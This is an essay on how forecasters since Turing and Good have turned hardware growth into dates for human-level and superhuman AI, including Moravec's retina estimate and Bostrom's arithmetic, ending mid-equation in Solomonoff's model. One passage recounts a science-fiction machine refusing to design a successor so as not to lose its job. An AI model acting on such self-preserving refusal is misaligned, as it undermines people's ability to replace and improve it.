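# Computing hardware progress and forecasts of general and superhuman AI

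## How a hardware trend becomes a forecast of machine intelligence

Computers have grown more powerful at a roughly exponential rate since the middle of the twentieth century, and for most of that time people have used this growth to predict when machines will match human intelligence. The basic method compares the power of present computers with an estimate of the power a machine would need to do what a human brain does. The growth rate then gives the number of years until computers reach that power. Later forecasters replaced the brain with other benchmarks and added models of investment and software, but still made much the same comparison.

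The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of the clearest early versions of this argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He concluded that the hardware for human-level AI would probably exist before 2025 and might exist as early as 2004. The paper is a good worked example because Bostrom shows every step, including the weak ones.

### Moore's law and its relatives

The growth rate in these forecasts usually comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate, about every two years since 1975. The original version was about the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, pointed out that adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, until large circuits come out defective too often. In 1965 the lowest-cost number was about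 50. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, saw that it had roughly doubled every year and projected 65,000 for 1975. He had little evidence for this, since the projection came from a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, analysed the causes of the trend in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). By the annual-doubling rule, complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Moore attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly wasting less of the chip's surface. Moore thought such cleverness could give at most another factor of four, and so expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

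Many forecasts instead use 18 months, a figure from David House, another Intel executive. House reasoned that if transistor counts doubled every two years and transistors also got faster, chip performance would double about every 18 months.

Transistors got faster because of Dennard scaling, the former rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, κ, and adjust the silicon's chemistry to suit. Switching delay falls by a factor of κ, while power and area both fall by κ², so the heat per unit of area stays the same. At κ = 5, the case they built and tested, twenty-five times as many transistors fit into the same space and each switches five times as fast, with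 no extra heat to remove. Until chipmakers lost this benefit in the mid-2000s, transistor counts and speed rose together, and treating them as one trend did little harm.

A forecast depends partly on price-performance, which is the computing power that one dollar buys, and on the total amount spent on a machine. A project with ten times the budget can have roughly ten times the computing power without any progress in chips. Bostrom first described Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed, conceded in a note that it was unclear exactly what the law was, and proposed restating it as computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. In a postscript from 2000, he specified the number to watch as the computing power that a sum like $100 million would buy.

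The history of AI research shows why a forecast needs to treat spending separately from price-performance. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Bostrom quotes, observed that AI researchers' computers had been stuck for decades at about one million instructions per second. Price-performance rose a thousandfold, but budgets fell by the same factor, from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s.

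### Units and targets

Modern forecasts measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. FLOP measures how much work a job takes, while FLOP/s, the number of these operations done per second, measures how fast a machine runs. "Compute" is the general word for both. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that a human lifetime of learning takes the same amount of computation.

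Older writers used plain "operations" or MIPS (millions of instructions per second), neither of which converts neatly to FLOP/s. Grace (2015) found that Moravec's estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, corresponds to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The two figures differ by a factor of about three, which is less than two doublings and much smaller than the other uncertainties.

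The targets are harder to define than the units. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) instead define it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Wording can move a forecast by decades. The RAND study reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Superintelligence is a more advanced target, which Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field", including social skills, general wisdom and science.

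### The argument and its arithmetic

Written out, the forecasting argument has four premises:

1. Hardware grows at a known rate.
2. Human-level intelligence needs a known amount of hardware.
3. The software arrives once the hardware is there.
4. Machines then go on past the human level.

The growth rate and the requirement together give only a date when sufficient hardware will exist. A forecast of AGI also needs the software premise, and a forecast of superintelligence needs the claim about going beyond AGI as well. Writers often don't separate these steps. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter described the common optimism as a belief that a single computer would have the brain's raw power in 20 to 30 years and that software would not lag far behind. Sarma and colleagues call such arguments "hardware parity" arguments.

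The date for the hardware comes from one formula:

**waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required power ÷ present power)**

The logarithm counts how many doublings separate the present machine from the required one. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and used two estimates for the brain, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷. The lower one is 67 times the present power, or about six doublings. The higher one needs about sixteen. Adding the waiting time to the end of 1997 gives these dates:

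| Required operations per second | Doublings needed | 12-month doubling | 18-month doubling | 24-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |

Bostrom used only the 12- and 18-month rates. His published ranges, 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024, are up to two years later than the formula gives, presumably because he rounded.

The thousandfold gap between the two brain estimates changes the forecast relatively little. It equals about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so it shifts the date by 15 years at an 18-month doubling time and 20 years at a two-year one. A tenfold error shifts it by about five years at the faster rate. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because a forecaster can be very unsure about the brain and still name a date to within a generation.

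An error in the doubling time behaves differently because it changes the whole wait in proportion, so it shifts the forecast most when the gap is wide. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025), for example, starts from models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and assumes an 18-month doubling time. It estimates that the model size needed for what it calls the Autonomous level in mathematics, law and coding is about 30 years away. That is twenty doublings, or roughly a millionfold increase. With a two-year doubling time, the same increase would take 40 years. The calculation also holds the methods of 2025 fixed, and any improvement in them would shrink the gap.

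The forecast also depends on which computer is taken as the present one. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected the required hardware in the 2020s, although his estimate for the brain was the same 10¹⁴ that gave Bostrom a date of 2004 to 2008. The dates differ because Moravec was asking about cheap machines, while Bostrom was asking about the world's best supercomputer. A personal computer in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of the requirement, and twenty doublings at 18 months each would close that gap in late 2027. Bostrom allowed for part of this difference by adding up to ten years for such hardware to reach AI researchers.

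The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that physical limits prevent an 18-month doubling time from lasting past 2250. But Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. This is hard to reconcile with his upper date of 2024, which he got by extending the law twelve years further.

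### What would count as evidence

Hardware growth is the one premise that people can check directly. They can count the components on a chip, time a computer on a standard problem and look up its price, and they can tell within a few years if an extrapolation was wrong. But past measurements do not guarantee the next doubling. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, called Moore's law "merely an observed regularity" that could stop at any time. The regularity arose partly because the chip industry used the law as a target.

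Bostrom wrote in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005. This exceeded the lower estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴, within the period he had forecast. He added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In this small test of the argument, the hardware forecast came true but human-level AI did not follow. The estimate of 10¹⁴ may have been too low, or the software may have been missing. Measuring hardware could not show which explanation was right.

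No human-level machine exists to measure, so forecasters estimate the computing requirement from the brain. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ comes from counting synapses and the signals that cross them. The figure of 10¹⁴ comes from Moravec's comparison of the retina with computer programs that do a similar job. Bostrom later estimated that a simulation at the level of detail the Blue Brain project planned would need about 2 × 10¹⁹. The highest estimate is 200,000 times the lowest, a gap that would take more than 26 years to close if computing power doubled every 18 months. None of these figures is a measurement of what intelligence needs, and Sarma and colleagues write that the link from brain-equivalent computation to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated". The brain could also overstate the requirement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that for most tasks the best possible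 algorithms would be far more than ten times as efficient as a biological brain on equally powerful hardware.

Forecasters have most often relied on conviction instead of evidence when assuming that software will keep up with hardware. In the essay *2006* (2007), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, asked whether theory and practical software would keep up, and answered, "We are convinced they will." He could point to rapid progress in learning algorithms, but that progress was far from enough to support a date for machine intelligence. Moravec's claim was closer to an empirical one. He held that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. If that is true, it gives the assumption about software real support.

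Bostrom argued that AI could not have succeeded in the 1970s, whatever the programmers did, because computers then had roughly the power of an insect's brain. This is a decent argument that hardware is necessary, but it does not show that hardware is enough, and Bostrom did not use it to claim that. He estimated the software separately, guessing that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years, around 2012. Since a machine needs both hardware and software, AGI arrives at the later of the two dates. Under the low estimate of the brain's computing power, the software date is the later one, and Bostrom himself called it "a wild guess".

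The claim that AI will surpass the human level also needs its own evidence. Part of that claim follows from hardware growth alone. If a human-level program runs on chips that double in speed every two years, then after fourteen years it thinks 128 times as fast, even if nobody improves the program. Bostrom called the result "weak superintelligence", since such a machine would have a human's abilities but run faster. The stronger claim is that AI systems will design better AI systems at a rising pace, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a modern version of this argument by comparing growth rates. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. If AI ever catches up and keeps growing at anything near that rate, it will soon far exceed humanity's combined thinking power.

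The conclusion depends on how much each additional unit of effort achieves, which a hardware trend does not measure. Bostrom acknowledged that AI research might run into diminishing returns once the easy improvements were gone, and saw no clear way to predict the outcome. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) rejects runaway growth even though it accepts Moore's law and a similar trend in which computations per unit of energy double every 19 months. It also expects superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

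## 1950 to 1998: estimating the computer a mind would need

The first estimate of the hardware needed for a thinking machine came fifteen years before Moore's law and concerned memory instead of speed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He meant the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found too meaningless to discuss.

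A digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program can mimic any machine that jumps between distinct states, so nobody would have to invent a special kind of machine for thinking. Turing therefore asked how much storage, speed and programming the imitation game would take, and suggested an answer for each.

### Turing's estimates of storage, speed and labour

Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity that ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he leaned towards the low end. He believed that higher thinking used only a very small fraction of the total and that most of the rest probably held visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if playing the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits.

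The computer Turing was using at Manchester stored about 165,000 bits, so reaching 10⁹ bits required a roughly 6,000-fold increase. He thought engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ bits, which left a 100-fold increase to achieve. Storage had to double only once every four years to get from the Manchester machine to 10⁹ bits in fifty years, which was slow by later standards.

Turing thought computers probably did not need to get any faster. The parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells, which he counted as a "margin of safety". But he was comparing single components. The brain has billions of nerve cells working at the same time, while the computers of 1950 carried out their instructions one after another, so a thousandfold advantage per part made up for little of the difference.

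Turing thought the main problem was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That comes to roughly 10⁹ digits, so he was assuming that programmers would fill the whole store by hand. He took the fifty years as given and worked out how many people the job would need.

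Turing thought three thousand person-years was too slow, so he suggested writing a much simpler program that simulated a child's mind, and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program, and he assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as raising a human child. This made the labour manageable, but he had been able to estimate the work of writing the larger program, and the new plan depended on a learning method that nobody had yet found.

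Turing predicted that by about 2000, a computer with 10⁹ bits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. This is a much lower bar than AGI. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view, but he defended publishing it because conjectures suggest useful research.

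### Good and the price of an artificial brain

The British statistician I. J. Good moved the discussion from memory to processing and cost. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he estimated that simulating all of a person's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would put up the money. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good used this figure as a unit and guessed that backers would offer at most a "millikeynes", or £100 million. At the exchange rate of the time, the simulation would have cost several hundred times that amount.

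Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, which would make them perhaps a million times faster than the brain. Unlike Turing, he weighed this speed against the brain's number of parts. By his figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, each with thousands of synapses. Even if one computer pulse did the work of one neuron firing, a machine that handled its pulses one at a time, a million times as fast, would fall short of the cortex by a factor of 5,000. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", and he imagined artificial neurons linked by tiny radio transmitters, with the accuracy of the tuning representing the strength of each connection.

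He was not certain of this. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain presumably uses part of its activity to back up its own components. A computer made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations per second than the brain performs.

In 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because people could make human brains by having children. Good replied that such a machine would indeed be uneconomical, but that if engineers could build one, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

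Open Philanthropy (2016), a research funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, quotes a passage that explains his reasoning more clearly in its review of old AI forecasts. Good argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, only a million of them in human form, and inferred that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one equivalent to a baby Newton only a small percentage on top of that. The inference about Newton is reasonable if he had slightly more of the same machinery as other people. If his machinery was organised differently, extra spending on hardware would not necessarily reproduce the difference.

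### The intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

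Good's step from general ability to machine design is safe, because his definition includes skill at designing machines. It is less obvious that a machine better than every human designer could improve on its own design. Large teams would presumably have spent years on that design, whereas Good's definition only requires the machine to surpass any single man, however clever. The machine might need many copies of itself, or a long time, to outdo the teams that built it.

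An explosion also requires that successive improvements not shrink too quickly. If each redesign adds half as much ability as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain, however many redesigns follow. If each adds at least as much as the last, the total gain has no limit. Turing had used a related analogy in 1950, comparing minds to atomic piles, the early nuclear reactors. The disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away in a small pile but grows in a large enough one. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical but did not answer. Good assumed that one could when he wrote "unquestionably".

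Good also did not say how fast this would happen. Each redesign takes time, materials and money, and an intelligence explosion with ten years between generations might look like ordinary industrial progress for a long time. The only obstacle he discussed came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

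He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected close cooperation between people and computers to produce impressive results by about 1980, which would attract large grants and leave twenty years for the remaining work. He did not calculate the date from his figures, and he presented his conclusions as mainly his own opinions.

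### McCarthy and Moravec on what AI lacked

Most AI researchers came to share Turing's view that programming was the main problem. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, held that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence but that the theory was missing. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) attributes to him the joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy had once expected the theory to come quickly. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites Moravec's claim that the Stanford project began in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

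In the early 1970s, Hans Moravec, a student of McCarthy's, was trying to get a computer to judge depth from pairs of images, but the laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was far too slow. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that this shortage of computing power distorted the whole field, and he estimated the size of the shortage in two ways.

Moravec based one derivation on vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and he assumed the visual cortex was thick enough to apply a thousand simple operations to each point of the image. At ten images per second, that makes 10¹⁰ operations per second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one operation to a million-point image, or about 6,250 operations per second, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec allowed a factor of ten for operations that a computer could skip. His other derivation treated each of 40 billion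 neurons as a switch that can change a thousand times a second, which gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second, compared with at most about 10⁷ for the PDP-10. From this he concluded that typical machines were about a million times too weak.

Moravec thought the gap could close in ten years. In 1976 about $1,000 bought a small machine somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars. Computing had been getting ten times cheaper every five years, and at that rate the cost would have taken fifteen years to fall to a million dollars. Moravec expected microprocessors to make computing a hundred times cheaper in the next five years and ten times cheaper in the five after that, so that a million dollars would buy the power of a human brain by 1986. He repeated the ten-year estimate in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978).

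McCarthy answered within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He thought existing computers could probably do it if people programmed them well enough, but conceded that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

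McCarthy objected most sharply to Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, calling it "simply false". A slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, given enough time and memory. On Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If brute-force vision worked, someone should be able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

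This is a good argument against the claim that the solutions already existed and needed only better hardware. It is weaker against another of Moravec's arguments, that researchers find methods by trying many and that faster machines let them try more. At nine hours per picture, a programmer who needs a thousand attempts waits about a year. Moravec compared this to early aviation, where designers refined their wings most effectively after they had an engine strong enough to get a poor aeroplane off the ground.

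The disagreement continued after the machines that started it were obsolete. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough. He wrote that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec (2000) distinguished reasoning from sensing. He found it plausible that existing hardware was enough for reasoning, but "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. This distinction seems fair, and each may have been right about the problem he worked on, which was mostly logic for McCarthy and robots for Moravec.

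### Moravec's retina calculation

By the mid-1980s Moravec wanted a more careful estimate, and he based it on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood what the retina does, and robot builders had written programs to do something similar. By comparing the two, he could estimate how many computer instructions it would take to match a given amount of nerve tissue. The best-known version of this estimate is in his 1998 paper on when hardware would match the brain.

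The retina sends its results to the brain along a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement, and the retina handles about ten images per second. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So the retina does the work of:

**1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS**

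The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain computes as much per unit of volume, it needs:

**1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second**

Moravec checked this result against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is one thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess. If so, the two were evenly matched and the estimate was about right.

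The check is weaker than it looks, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain used its computing power for chess. If the brain's capacity were a billion MIPS, the same match would imply an efficiency of 1 in 300, which sounds no less plausible. McCarthy argued that chess programs used huge amounts of computation to make up for missing understanding, and that better understanding would allow human-level chess with far less. On that view, Deep Blue needed its speed because its programmers understood too little, so that speed is little evidence of the computing power of Kasparov's brain.

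In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, an excerpt from his book *Robot* (1998), Moravec also checked the estimate against the brain's memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and if each stores one byte, the total is 100 million megabytes. With the estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain's computing power, this gives one megabyte per MIPS, about the ratio that computers have tended to have. But Moravec attributed the ratio in computers to users' preference for machines that work on a human timescale, so the match is a weak test of the brain estimate. The memory figure equals 8 × 10¹⁴ bits, which is close to the top of the range that Turing reported in 1950 and 800,000 times what he thought the imitation game required.

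### From the retina to the whole brain

The journal that published Moravec's paper also printed readers' comments and his replies. The longest exchange is with Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. In another, the neuroscience researcher Anders Sandberg questioned whether the retina was a good sample of the brain. The retina is highly optimised, has a repetitive layout and must be nearly flat to work, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more in the same space.

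Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He thought his estimate could be too high, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into ordinary tissue. He thought it could also be too low, because the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs there.

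Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons and the retina has 10⁸, so by neuron count the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure one or two orders of magnitude too small, but the lower ratio means the figure was too large. Scaling by neuron count gives an estimate of 1 million to 10 million MIPS.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled by neuron count and got 10 million MIPS. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He argued that two small neurons require as much material and energy as one twice as large, so evolution should maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. The argument is sensible, but he had a measurement of computation per unit of volume only for the retina.

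The estimate also depends on what counts as retina. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), Moravec left out the light-sensing cells and counted only the processing circuitry, which takes up a tenth of a millimetre of the retina's half-millimetre thickness and weighs 0.02 grams. The brain is 75,000 times heavier, so he multiplied the retina's computing power by that ratio and rounded the result to the same 100 million MIPS. Including the light-sensing cells would have cut the ratio and the estimate by a factor of about five.

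Sandberg based his estimate on the cortex instead of the retina. He grouped cortical neurons into about 10⁸ columns, with 10¹⁴ links between them and around 100 signals per second on each link. At one instruction per signal, this makes 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec had counted switching events himself in 1976, but he replied that the end result was what mattered, "not the fuss in doing it", and that counting such events was not a very useful way to measure computation.

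Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for 10¹¹ neurons allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. He cared more about matching the brain's results than its mechanism, so his figure assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom pointed out that if engineers can only learn to write such programs by studying a complete artificial brain, the first such brain will have to run without them and will need a much larger computer. Moravec's number is therefore best read as the requirement for a mature design, not necessarily for the first one.

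### Setting the date

To get a date, Moravec still had to decide how much someone would pay for such a machine. In 1998 the largest supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. That speed was within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's requirement, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he did not think anyone would use them for AI, because physicists needed them for simulations and there were already plenty of people to do human work. He therefore based his forecast of the 2020s on machines that cost about $1,000.

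David Villa, one of the commenters, thought this too pessimistic. He argued that if twenty million dollars brought a machine close to the human level, thirty or forty million might take it beyond, and the machine could do the remaining work itself. This applies Good's argument about doubling the cost to a particular budget. Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that nobody in power saw a need for it. Because computing power grows only in proportion to spending but exponentially with time, he was content to work patiently towards AI around 2020.

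Grace found the $1,000 threshold hard to understand. A $1,000 machine working forty hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times as much. Grace suggested a threshold of $1 million, roughly the value of a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour. With prices falling tenfold every four years, the higher threshold brings the date forward by about twelve years. Grace also calculated that hardware matching Moravec's estimate already rented for about $3 an hour in 2015.

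Moravec revised the estimate and the date several times. His account from 2004 describes most of the changes:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Instructions per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Vision and neuron switching | About 10¹² | $1 million of linked processors | About 1986 |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
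| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| 2008 | Retina circuitry, scaled by weight | 10¹⁴ | Personal computer | About 2028 to 2038 |

Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose tenfold and his target price for the computer fell tenfold, so the required computing power per dollar rose a hundredfold. His forecast date barely changed because his newer data showed price-performance growing faster than before, doubling every year in the late 1990s.

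By 2008 Moravec was less optimistic about the pace. A typical personal computer was then 10,000 times too weak, and he expected the gap to close in 20 or 30 years. Closing it would take about thirteen doublings, which implies a doubling time of 18 to 27 months. His figures for home computers support the slower pace, as they rose from a little over 100 MIPS in 1997 to about 10,000 in 2008, or one doubling every 20 months. Grace, however, knew of no evidence for a slowdown and found that prices in 2015 were in line with Moravec's curve from the 1990s. Moravec may have been tracking the ordinary home computer, while Grace tracked the cheapest available computing.

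Moravec's dates for human-level robots were later than his dates for the hardware. In the 2008 article, he expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040, and according to its subtitle, robot brains will start to rival human intelligence by 2050. A 1999 version of *Rise of the Robots* already had the same subtitle, so the 2050 date does not show that he had become more cautious by 2008.

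### Whether software follows hardware

All of these dates depend on Moravec's claim that AI improves at the pace of the computers its researchers can get. His main evidence was that the computing power available to each AI program stalled at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, a period when the field disappointed its founders. After 1990 that power doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across the country.

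Chess served as a comparison because computer companies sponsored it for publicity and gave it their best machines throughout. IBM's first full chess program played very badly in 1958, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Moravec attributed the improvement to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endgames, careful tuning and, mainly, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves the machines could explore.

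Robin Hanson, an economist, suspected that the sample of fields was biased. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because these fields seemed to be limited by computing power. They had chosen problems that they believed were limited by knowledge, meaning how many facts a program contained. Progress in the fields they avoided is weak evidence about progress on the problems they chose. Moravec thought that these researchers had misjudged their own problem. In his view, they were capturing only the conscious part of thought, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous processing power as well as enormous knowledge.

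Hanson also argued that if Moravec were right and the speed of each researcher's computer sets the pace, a funder should fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through this case with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers start with 100 MIPS each, the cost of computing halves every year, and full AI arrives when their machines reach 100 million MIPS, in year 20. Keeping 125 researchers with eight times the power each would bring the date forward to year 17. Keeping ten with supercomputers would bring it forward to year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time.

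This reply concedes part of the original claim. If researchers need a certain amount of trial and error, then progress depends on people as well as machines, and a forecast has to account for how the two combine. Hanson asked for a production function giving the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any amount of computing power. Without one, he noted, the model leads to an odd policy. If adding researchers never made each of them less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases but maintained that computing power was the limit under the conditions of the time.

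The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch offered the fifth-generation project as a historical counterexample. The project had emphasized how many logical inferences its machines would perform per second, but little came of it. Duch wrote that an intelligent machine needed the proper structure as well as speed. Moravec replied that nobody expects human intelligence from a mouse, whose brain is only a thousand times smaller than a human's, yet AI researchers' computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This reply was consistent with Duch's view, since he had already called speed necessary.

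Moravec thought the structure would also come, because evolution had produced intelligence through small steps, each useful in itself, and by his estimate in no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments. He thought engineers could follow a similar path and look at the biological answers along the way. He expected a commercial robot industry to pay for the work, with machines as capable as lizards by 2010.

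He also described the evidence that would count against him. If greater computing power does not eventually lead to human-level abilities, he wrote in the 2008 article, people will find human or animal skills that robots still cannot perform after their computers have matched the whole brain. This test requires knowing when a computer has matched the brain, and the estimates that Moravec and Sandberg exchanged in 1998 ranged from 10¹² to 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

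## 1985 to 2010: the singularity in transhumanist and futurist writing

Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power to estimate when hardware would match the human brain. From the mid-1980s, other writers extended the trend past that date and asked what would happen once machines designed the next computers. Many expected a singularity, the point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow. The estimate of a brain's computing power became part of a theory of history in which evolution, human technology and machine intelligence form one accelerating process.

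Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and the brain's capacity. Transhumanists did much of the early arguing about the singularity, especially on the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, expressed the idea in equations. *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) listed the milestones he expected. Researchers would find a general theory of problem solving, then build machines that could improve themselves and read almost any English text. A machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science would follow. Later machines would match the whole community of computer scientists, and then far exceed it.

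Solomonoff thought the general theory was the bottleneck. He estimated it would take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely, and expected human-level machines within roughly a decade after that. He complained that the commercial success of expert systems (programs built from the facts and rules of one specialised field) was drawing bright students away from theory.

Hardware costs mattered most for the last two milestones. Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve every four years. Ten thousand such machines, enough to equal the world's computer scientists, would then fall from $100 billion in 1985 to $100 million in 2025. He modelled what would happen next with two equations:

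**dc/dt = R × x**

**d(ln x)/dt = A × c**

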